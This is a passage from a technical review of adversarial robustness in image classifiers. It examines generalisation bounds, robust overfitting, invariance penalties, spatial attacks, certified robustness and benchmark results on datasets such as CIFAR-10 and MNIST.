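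A lemma meant to justify the curvature assumption is also false in general. For a linear model with loss $-y\,w\cdot x$ and attacks of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is $-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The ordinary loss has no curvature, so by the lemma the curvature of the worst-case loss should be the same for all $w$. But in two or more dimensions, this curvature grows without limit as $w$ approaches 0.

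Wang, Liu and Gao also tested data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data, and they altered the test data in the same way. They found that stronger poisoning reduced both the robust generalisation gap and robust test accuracy, so a small gap can accompany a high risk.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex analysis to $K$ learners that each hold $N$ examples and repeatedly average their parameters with those of their neighbours. The gap for each learner is at most

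$$2\alpha TL\left(L_z\varepsilon+\frac{L}{KN}\right).$$

Adding learners reduces the second term but leaves the attack term unchanged. In simulations with ten learners, ten examples each and 200 input dimensions, the gap for logistic regression grew with $\varepsilon$ and $T$. The gap was smaller when all learners communicated than when they worked alone, but the bound does not capture this difference. The non-convex case remains open.

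### Retraining on the pseudo-distributions

The pseudo-distribution changes as the model changes during adversarial training. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the later distributions are harder to learn. They saved the model at several checkpoints and used PGD to generate adversarial versions of every training and test image for each saved model. They then trained a new network from scratch on each checkpoint's perturbed training images, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the corresponding perturbed test images. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

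| Dataset | Earlier checkpoint | Retraining error | Later checkpoint | Retraining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 3.6% | 120 | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 19.0% | 120 | 49.0% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 10 classes | 20 | 21.7% | 60 | 38.5% |

The increases coincided with robust overfitting. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the retraining error stayed low. On CIFAR-10, a stronger penalty on the weights during adversarial training reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the retraining error.

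Tian and Mao link the increase to local dispersion, which measures how far apart the attack leaves two points that start near the same image. Let $A_t(x+u)$ be the result of an attack on the model at checkpoint $t$ that starts from $x+u$ and stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ in every pixel. The local dispersion is

$$D_t(x,y)=\mathbb E_{u,u'}\big\|A_t(x+u)-A_t(x+u')\big\|_2^2,$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent, uniformly random changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dispersion rose during training even though the attacked images moved closer to the originals on average. Tian and Mao suggest that the decision boundary becomes more irregular, so that nearby starting points lead the attack in different directions.

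They assume that the natural images are themselves slightly perturbed versions of images from an unobserved, perfectly robust distribution $P^*$. For a loss function $f$ that is $L$-Lipschitz in the input and lies between 0 and $B$, their theorem bounds the difference between its average on $n$ attacked examples and its expected value by

$$\frac{2L}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{P^*}[D_t]}+\frac{2L\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}2}+1\right)$$

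with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This theorem does not explain the measured association between dispersion and retraining error. If $f$ does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound smaller than the theorem's last term alone, so the bound does not need dispersion. If $f$ comes from a network trained on the data, the bound needs a term for the richness of the function class. Without that term, the bound can fail. For example, if all images are at least a distance $s$ apart, a function with slope $B/s$ can equal 0 on every training image and $B$ on every other image.

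In this experiment, Tian and Mao treat the attacked training and test images as independent samples from the same distribution, but the saved model had already learned from the training images and not from the test images. Attacks may therefore alter the two sets differently, especially once the model has overfitted. Part of the rise in retraining error could come from this mismatch rather than from a distribution that is harder to learn. To separate the two explanations, one could split the training images in half, using one half to train the attacked model and the other to retrain the new network.

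The saved model depends on the training images, so a proof cannot treat the model's pseudo-distribution as fixed and apply an ordinary bound to the attacked versions of those images. Tu and colleagues faced the same obstacle. A developer could make the ordinary bound valid by perturbing fresh images to fool the saved model and training a new network on them. But that bound would cover attacks on the saved model, and an attacker could choose different perturbations for the new network.

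## Experiments that test the assumptions

Several assumptions behind the consistency-penalty theorem concern the trained network's outputs, so a developer can check them only after training. Wang and colleagues made such checks on rotated MNIST digits in their 2020 preprint. They and other groups also tested whether the training methods that follow from the theory make networks more robust.

### How often A2 holds

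Wang and colleagues rotated 1,000 training digits by 60 degrees and counted how many satisfied A2 in each of three networks. A rotated digit satisfies A2 if the network's output for it is at least as close to the output for its original as to the output for any other training image. They repeated the test on a harder set, in which half the images were copies of the other half rotated by 15 degrees. An original rotated by 60 degrees is only 45 degrees from its copy, so the copy's output may well be closer than the original's.

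| | Plain training | With augmentation | With worst-case augmentation and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 holds, original set | 0.5% | 15.2% | 99.9% |
| Paired distance ÷ greedy distance | 1.43 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| A2 holds, harder set | 0.1% | 2.1% | 71.1% |
| Paired distance ÷ greedy distance | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.02 |

The ratios show how well the paired distance, which matches each image with its own rotated copy, approximates the Wasserstein distance. Computing the exact Wasserstein distance took too much computation, so Wang and colleagues matched each image in turn with its nearest remaining neighbour. This greedy matching never gives a smaller distance than the optimal matching, so the true ratios are at least as large as those in the table.

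The test did not use the probabilities that appear in the theorem. In the plain network, the paired distances for the original set add up to 217,968, or about 218 per image, but the $\ell_1$ distance between two probability vectors is at most 2. The distances must come from logits or some other internal representation, where the nearest neighbour may not be the same image as it is under the probabilities. A2 also becomes harder to satisfy as the training set grows, because every added image is another candidate for nearest neighbour. A rate of 99.9% among 1,000 digits therefore does not show that A2 would hold for all 60,000 digits in the MNIST training set.

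An assumption that holds only because training enforced it can still support a valid bound, because the theorem applies to the finished network and the developer can compute all the outputs that A2 compares. But the upper bound does not need A2, as explained in the section on the consistency penalty. A poor classifier can also satisfy A2 at a high rate. For example, a network that ignores its input satisfies it perfectly. Enforcing A2 on training images does not guarantee anything about new images. Such a guarantee depends on the complexity term, which this experiment did not examine.

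### Which part of A6 held

In a plain network, A6 held for over 74% of 50,000 samples. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they counted its certainty condition or its ratio condition. The certainty condition requires the correct label to have a probability of 1 under every transformation, but their plain network classified only 28.9% of test digits correctly at all five rotations. For every other digit, some rotation reduced the probability of the correct label to 1/2 or less. If the training digits behaved similarly, the certainty condition could hold for at most 29% of them, so the 74% must refer to the ratio condition.

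The ratio condition holds automatically when no rotation changes the prediction, which was the case for about 29% of the digits. For the other 71%, the probability of the correct label must fall by a factor of at least $e$. If the condition failed for 26% of all digits, it held for about 63% of the digits whose prediction changed.

The theorem requires every example to satisfy the condition, but the bound can be loosened to allow exceptions. Each violation adds at most $1/n$ to the difference between the worst-case and ordinary training risks, so a violation rate of 26% adds at most 0.26 to the bound, though the certainty condition would still fail.

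### Indirect evidence for A3

A direct test of A3 would check whether, of all pairs among the five rotations, the 0- and 60-degree rotations produce the most distant output distributions. Wang and colleagues instead compared two training methods. The first used a single extreme transformation with a consistency penalty, and the second searched the whole family for the worst transformation, without a penalty. The first method had higher worst-case accuracy in four of six tests. A second table in the preprint lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 contrast as 68.7% instead of 63.3%, which would make it five of six.

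This comparison changes both the transformations and the penalty, so the penalty could explain the result even if A3 is false. When both methods used the penalty, searching the whole family gave better results in five of the six tests, and the two tables disagree on the sixth, CIFAR-10 contrast. The largest difference was on CIFAR-10 rotations, at 64.9% against 51.7%, so training on the two extremes was a poor substitute for the whole family there.

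On CIFAR-10 contrast, adding the penalty to worst-case training reduced robustness, and the search for the worst case may have been the reason. The search picked the two moderately faded versions of an image only 10% to 15% as often as the two most faded ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network trained too much on images that were inherently hard to recognise and too little on the rest.

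### Two transformations in training, all of them in testing

Wang and colleagues (2022) compared six penalties on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used three transformation families: texture changes that remove fine detail, rotations of up to 60 degrees, and contrast changes that fade or invert the image. They trained the networks on only two versions of each image, the original and one extreme version, but tested them on the whole family. Each result is an average over three random seeds. The table gives worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10.

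| Family | No augmentation | Augmentation | With $\ell_1$ penalty | With squared $\ell_2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 38.3% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| Rotation | 15.3% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 54.5% | 77.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% |

Augmentation alone accounts for most of the improvement. On rotation, it added 33.7 percentage points, and the squared $\ell_2$ penalty added another 2.1. However, the penalty lowered accuracy on upright images from 81.1% with augmentation alone to 78.1%.

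Results with the two penalties differ by at most 0.4 points, too little to favour either given the variation between runs. Both penalties measure distances between logits, so neither is the penalty in the theorem.

The way Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight may also exaggerate the penalty's benefit. They tried eight weights for each penalty and reported the one with the highest robust accuracy. They describe no separate validation set for this choice. Plain augmentation had no weight to tune. If the weight made no difference and single runs varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of eight three-run averages would exceed the true mean by about 0.8 points, a substantial part of the 2.1-point gain on rotation.

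### What the invariance score measures

The 2022 paper argues that a network can be robust without being invariant, and introduces an invariance score to measure the difference. To compute it, all test images of one class are taken and $t$ transformed versions of each are made. For every version, the procedure finds the $t$ versions with the closest outputs and calculates the share that came from the same image. The score is the average of these shares over all versions and classes. If the transformations include the identity, the score usually lies between $1/t$ and 1.

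Robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted label stays correct, whereas the invariance score depends on how far an image's outputs move compared with the distance to other images of the same class. On MNIST with contrast transformations, one penalty used a second network trained to distinguish original outputs from transformed ones. This gave a robust accuracy of 97.7% but an invariance score of 20.0%, close to the minimum of 16.7% for six transformations. A network can also have an invariance score of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0% if it gives each image its own wrong output that stays the same under every transformation.

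The score also depends on how well the network separates different images of the same class. A network that gives every image of a class the same output under every transformation is perfectly invariant, but all the distances within the class are then tied, so an image's nearest neighbours are mostly versions of other images and the score is very low. This may help explain why the $\ell_1$ penalty on CIFAR-10 rotations gave a lower score (40.7%) than training without augmentation (47.3%), although robust accuracy was more than three times as high. For a guarantee, comparing the distance with the network's margin is more useful, as in the margin bound derived earlier.

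### The difficulty of finding the worst rotation

For rotations and shifts, an incomplete search can greatly underestimate the worst-case risk. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three searches over rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The first followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps, the second took the worst of ten random transformations, and the third tried all 775 points of a grid. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each search.

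| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, a gradient search over rotations and shifts gives an error rate of 37.3%, but a grid search shows that the worst-case error rate is at least 97.2%. Gradient methods work much better for small pixel changes. For rotations and shifts, the loss has many low peaks and flat regions where the gradient search gets stuck.

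Ten random tries can also miss rare failures. If 5% of transformations cause an error on an image, ten independent tries miss all of them with probability $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. The grid can miss some too, but Yang and colleagues found only slightly lower accuracy with 7,500 grid points than with 775.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted which rotation angles fooled ImageNet classifiers. For many images, the harmful angles formed several separate intervals, so a classifier can be correct at both extreme angles and still fail between them. This does not refute A3, which concerns distances between output distributions over the whole dataset rather than predictions on individual images.

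Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness of gradient search in an aircraft landing system. The system uses a network to locate the corners of a runway so that a geometric solver can calculate the aircraft's position. Gradient search over camera rotations often found smaller errors than random sampling. They replaced gradient search with a global search that repeatedly divides the range of transformations and keeps the regions that could still contain the worst one. Within ten iterations, the global search discarded over 80% of the search space, and it found cases where the position error exceeded the safety limit of 1,000 metres.

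The theory behind this global search requires the error to be Lipschitz in the transformation parameters, the same kind of condition that Mustafa and colleagues use in their covering proof. The condition fails if a rotation makes the system select a different detected object as the runway, because the estimated position can then jump. Even when the condition holds, the theory guarantees only that the search converges eventually, so a short run gives only a lower bound on the worst error.

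### Penalties with random and worst-case transformations

Yang and colleagues tested penalties on the same range of rotations and on shifts of up to 3 pixels, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers. They trained networks on transformations from the whole range, using either one drawn at random or the worst of ten. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs on the original and transformed images. Results are averages over five runs, and "robust" figures are accuracies under the 775-point grid search.

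| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

The penalty helps much more here than in the 2022 experiments of Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it adds 14.9 points to random augmentation, which then outperforms searching for the worst of ten transformations without a penalty. One likely reason is that these networks were trained on transformations from the whole range, so the penalty could also align their outputs at intermediate angles. The transformation families and networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

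Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by robust accuracy on the test set, which again favours the penalised methods. But this bias is too small to explain the gains, and a wide range of weights beat training without a penalty.

The penalty also improved accuracy on unaltered SVHN images but not on CIFAR-10. This fits the paper's theorem, which predicts such an improvement only if the data naturally contain transformed versions of the same image. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, which appear at many angles.

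Invariance can be built into a network's architecture instead of encouraged by a penalty. One network designed to handle quarter turns, shifts and reflections reached a robust accuracy of 16.9% on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation, and 71.6% after training on random rotations. More recent designs do better for shifts alone. The network in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) classified 70.5% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and 69.9% under the worst whole-pixel shift, while the baseline fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. Another design kept its 68.4% accuracy under whole-pixel shifts but fell to 62.9% under the worst half-pixel shift.

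A model can have a low invariance penalty and still be poorly trained. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tested such a penalty on ten architectures that classify three-dimensional point clouds. In one of them, the penalty fell almost to zero while validation accuracy stayed between 10% and 19% for the first ten passes through the data. Final accuracy on unaltered data was 75.3%, compared with 89.2% for the baseline, and the problem recurred in all three repetitions. Training on the transformed data without the penalty also failed, so the penalty was not the cause. Raising the penalty's weight gradually over the first ten passes solved the problem for this architecture, but the same schedule helped only five of the eight architectures in the original study and hurt the other three.

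*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) regularises attribution maps, which show the image regions that influence a prediction. In one example, a baseline network misclassifies a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker, while the regularised network classifies it correctly. Such examples illustrate the method but do not measure worst-case risk.

### Training on one family and testing on another

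The bounds assume that the transformations encountered in use belong to the family the developer planned for. Wang and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 images rotated clockwise by up to 60 degrees, using worst-case augmentation and a penalty. Its accuracy was 88.7% on images rotated 30 degrees clockwise, but 48.5% on images rotated 30 degrees anticlockwise and 40.1% at 60 degrees anticlockwise.

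Robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over reliably to rotations and shifts. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, adversarial training against pixel changes reduced accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST, and raised it only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) similarly found that architectural changes that made a network robust to shifts did not help with rotation or scaling.

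Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks trained on augmented images against small pixel attacks. Earlier studies had attributed gains in robustness to newer augmentation methods, but had always combined them with classical ones such as flips and rotations. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested the newer methods separately, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100% and averaged the results over three repetitions.

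| Augmentation used alone | Robustness to pixel attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blends images and labels) | Much worse | Slightly worse |
| Manifold Mixup (blends internal representations) | Much worse | Much better |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | Much worse | Much better |
| CutOut (removes part of an image) | Slightly worse | Slightly better |
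| Images from a diffusion model | Little change | Much worse |
| Classical (rotation, flips, colour changes) | Much better | Much better |

Combining any of the newer methods with classical augmentation made networks more robust than using no augmentation. Robustness also depended on the share of augmented images, especially for Mixup and CutMix, which made networks less robust as the share increased. Earlier studies usually tested only one share, which can hide this effect.

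These results do not contradict the theorems. The independence condition in A1 excludes Mixup and CutMix. CutOut alters one image at a time and usually preserves its label, but removing a patch differs in kind from the attack. The theory also does not cover the improvement from classical augmentation, because rotations and flips do not include the small pixel changes that the attacker used.

The experiments tested only weak attacks, limited to a change of 1/255 per colour value or a total Euclidean length of 0.1, on networks without adversarial training. The results therefore do not show that the newer methods are harmful when a developer combines them with adversarial training, as Gowal and colleagues did with generated images. Results may also differ between datasets. In the DRO-Augment experiments on Fashion-MNIST, for instance, augmented images alone improved robust accuracy.

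Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also measured how often random perturbations changed a network's prediction. Networks whose predictions changed more often tended to be more vulnerable to attack. But on CIFAR-10, random perturbations changed only about 0.3% to 1% of predictions, while attacks caused errors on roughly half of the images or more.

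## How large the bounds are beside measured error

The finite-class bound was vacuous for the 100-megabyte network in the opening section, and the result is similar for ResNet-18, the image network in several of the experiments above. Its CIFAR-10 version has about 11.2 million 32-bit parameters, so $\log|\Theta|$ is about $2.5\times10^8$. With 50,000 training images, the complexity term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5\times10^8}{2\times50{,}000}}\approx50.$$

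Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 12 billion images. Alternatively, the developer could restrict training to networks on a list made before seeing the data, but the list would have to be short enough for 180 bytes to identify any network on it.

This term is the same with and without an adversary, but the measured gaps differ greatly. For networks that fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, Tian and Mao report a test error of about 4% after standard training and up to 44% under attack after adversarial training.

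### Why products of norms are so large

Bounds based on the size of the weights are usually vacuous too, as the computed values for VGG-19 in the section on training algorithms show. Many of them multiply together one norm per layer. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that the logarithm of the product of Frobenius norms was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10, a larger network. If this is a natural logarithm, even 50 corresponds to a product of about $5\times10^{21}$. If the norms were squared first, as in some versions of the measure, the product of the unsquared norms would still be about $7\times10^{10}$. Dividing by the square root of the number of training examples, $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$, leaves more than $10^8$ in either case.

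Such products assume that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, but together they leave the input unchanged. In a network of 18 layers that alternate this way, the product of the spectral norms is 262,144, although the output changes no faster than the input.

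Keeping every spectral norm at 1 removes the effect of their product but does not make the bound small, because the bound also grows with depth and width. One example is the PAC-Bayes bound for a single noise-free network with ten layers of 512 units and orthogonal weight matrices. With 50,000 images of Euclidean norm 10, a margin of 1 and no attack, its complexity term is about 2,100 before the constant factor.

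The norms can also grow with the amount of training data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks without an adversary on MNIST samples of different sizes, using one image at a time. They stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Two norm-based bounds, including the ordinary version of the PAC-Bayes bound above, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the test error by about 45% but multiplied the bounds by about 2.6 or more. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when training used larger batches. The finite-class bound avoids this problem because its numerator is fixed before training.

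### A test on fresh images

A developer can avoid the complexity term altogether by testing the finished network on images that played no part in training. The network is then a single fixed model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its worst-case losses directly. With 10,000 fresh images and 95% confidence,

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\text{worst-case test error}+\sqrt{\frac{\log20}{20{,}000}}\approx\text{worst-case test error}+0.012.$$

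The allowance of 1.2 percentage points does not depend on the network's size. If the developer uses the same images to choose the best of 200 saved versions of the network, the union bound raises the allowance to 2.0 points.

The inequality requires the worst transformation of every test image. If an attack misses it, the measured error is too low.

The difference can exceed the allowance for sampling. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network listed has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced that network, reports 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD, almost 3 points more. The gap was larger in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), where a stronger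 attack lowered the estimated robust accuracy of one MNIST network by over 22 points compared with PGD.

AutoAttack may also miss some harmful changes, so its result gives a lower bound on the network's per-example worst-case risk (23.5%, with 95% confidence) but no upper bound.

### Certificates give the upper estimate

A certified method proves that no change up to a given size can alter a prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks that developers build to have a known Lipschitz constant $L$. If an input moves a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, the vector of class scores moves at most $L\varepsilon$, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. The prediction therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

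$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=1$ and a difference of 0.3 between the two scores, this radius is 0.21, and computing it takes one run of the network. Finding an exact answer for an ordinary ReLU network is an NP-complete problem. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, usually needs thousands of runs and gives only a probabilistic certificate.

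The certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a large enough certified radius. It never exceeds the true robust accuracy, so one minus the certified accuracy is an upper estimate of the worst-case error. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 70% on 10,000 fresh images, and an attack causes errors on 25% of them. With at least 90% confidence, its per-example worst-case risk is then between 23.8% and 31.2%. No bound based on the network's complexity is nearly this precise.

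Certificates usually cover much smaller changes than the standard attacks make. A common certified radius for CIFAR-10 is a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or 0.14, while an attack that changes every colour value by 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

An error in the certifying program can also invalidate the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. They also warn that the power method, a common way of estimating spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and every certified radius too large.

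### Robust overfitting

Early measurements of the robust generalisation gap depended heavily on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test error throughout adversarial training. The error dropped soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose again. The table shows the lowest error during training and the average error over the last five passes through the data, for attacks that can change each colour value only by a limited amount.

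| Dataset | Attack size | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method with a published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that the published TRADES result also relied on early stopping, because the error in their reproduction rose from 44.1% to 50.6% by the end of training. They also tried weight penalties, CutOut, Mixup and extra unlabelled images. Only the extra images improved on early stopping, but the results with them varied widely from one epoch to the next.

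The finite-class bound does not help decide when to stop training. Its complexity term stays the same throughout, so the bound differs between saved networks only through their training error. It is lowest for the last network, which in these experiments had a higher test error than an earlier one.

### Where robust accuracy stands

Robust error on CIFAR-10 has fallen considerably since 2020, largely through more data and larger networks. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached it with a network trained on 300 million generated images, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The leaderboard figure is slightly higher, at 75.28%, which *MeanSparse* reached by making the internal features of an already trained network sparser. Bunzel reports an average robust accuracy of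 53.44% over all 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this attack size.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best network without adversarial training. For the ten most robust networks on CIFAR-100, the average shortfall is 21 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture as the baseline for about half of the 186 networks in his comparison.

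Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more data and computing power could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are. Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the network with 74% required.

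In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues also found that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label, including a horse that people no longer recognised. The theory assumes that transformations preserve the correct label, which is false for these images at the standard attack size of 8/255. Benchmarks still count the original label as correct, so a network that labelled every image as people do would have a measured robust error of about 10%.

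With 300 million images, the finite-class complexity term for the 11.2-million-parameter network falls to 0.64, so the bound is informative only if the worst-case training risk is below 0.36. For the 316-million-parameter network, the term is still 3.4. Both figures apply to generated images, so a bound for real photographs would also have to include the total variation term from the section on generated samples.

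Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, adding 10,000 test images to a training set of 50,000 would gain about 1.3 points, which is roughly what a developer gives up by keeping them for testing. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could fit the training set robustly, so Prach and Lampert conclude that the main obstacle is generalisation rather than capacity.

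They also construct problems in which the robust gap is close to its maximum. Each input has 22 coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and a random rule assigns a label to every combination. One more coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right until an adversary sets it to 0. A robust classifier therefore has to apply the rule to the other 22, but 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of their combinations. On average over the possible rules, every learner has a robust error of at least 49%, although a classifier that applies the rule would have none. Like the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, this result applies to artificial data, but it means that no proof can give a small bound for all distributions on which some robust classifier exists.

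### Can a vacuous bound rank models?

A bound of 50 could still be useful if networks with lower bounds generalised better. Kim and colleagues tested this for many of the quantities that appear in bounds. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They measured each network's robust generalisation gap with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but no network withstood it on more than 65% of test images.

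The Kendall rank correlation compares all pairs of networks. It is 1 if the network with the higher value has the larger gap in every pair, $-1$ if it has the smaller gap in every pair, and 0 if it has the larger gap in half of the pairs. Kim and colleagues also calculated the correlation within groups of networks that had a similar average loss on attacked training images.

| Quantity measured on the training set or the weights | All networks | Networks with similar loss under attack |
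|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | $-0.03$ | $-0.23$ |
| Product of spectral norms | $-0.13$ | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.18 | $-0.11$ |
| Path norm (sums squared weights over all paths through the network) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, under attack | 0.59 | $-0.19$ |
| Average probability margin, under attack | 0.79 | 0.13 |
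| Length of the input gradient | $-0.42$ | $-0.35$ |

The product of spectral norms, which appears in many bounds for networks, predicts the gap poorly. The product of Frobenius norms does better when the architecture is fixed. Its correlation with the gap is then 0.37, so it orders about 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

The high correlation for the margin is less informative than it seems, because a network with large margins on attacked training images has a low worst-case training risk, which by itself widens the gap. The correlation nearly disappears among networks with similar training loss. Kim and colleagues attribute the high correlation for flatness to its ability to separate robust networks from non-robust ones.

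The length of the input gradient best predicts the gap between training and test error on attacked images, but not in the expected direction. In the first-order bounds, a longer gradient means a higher worst-case loss, yet here it was associated with a smaller gap. A small gap does not imply robustness, however, because a network that fails on every attacked image in both training and testing also has a gap of 0.

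Most of these correlations also varied widely with the training set-up. On more than 100 networks from RobustBench, the margin and the input gradient remained informative, but for CIFAR-10 the correlations for the path norm and the Frobenius product fell to 0.02 and 0.10. Similar problems arise in training without an adversary, where *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures and found none that reliably ranked networks by generalisation in every setting. *Position* (2025), on the fragility of such measures, recommends checking how each one reacts to small changes in training. One bound was stable because it depends on the functions a network computes instead of on its weights, but this also prevents it from reflecting how the training procedure affects generalisation.

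### The limits of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem is more fundamental than loose constants. Most of the bounds above rely on uniform convergence, which means that the risk and the training risk are close for every model in a class at once. They describe a linear classifier that generalises well although every uniform convergence bound for it is nearly vacuous, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

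Each input in their example has a few informative coordinates and $D$ coordinates of noise. The informative part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise is a Gaussian vector of length about $\sqrt{32}$. Training starts from zero weights and adds each training input multiplied by its label, so the weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

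On a new example, the informative part contributes 4 to the margin and the noise contributes almost nothing if $D$ is large enough, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training example, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain that example's noise vector. Reversing the noise in every training example changes each margin to about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

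Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as likely a training set as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may fail on a small fraction of training sets, but these must be the same sets for every classifier. If that fraction is at most a quarter, the bound holds on both some training set and its reversed version. The classifier trained on the first has an error of 1 on the second and a true risk of at most a tiny $\epsilon$, so the bound must be at least $1-\epsilon$.

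Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

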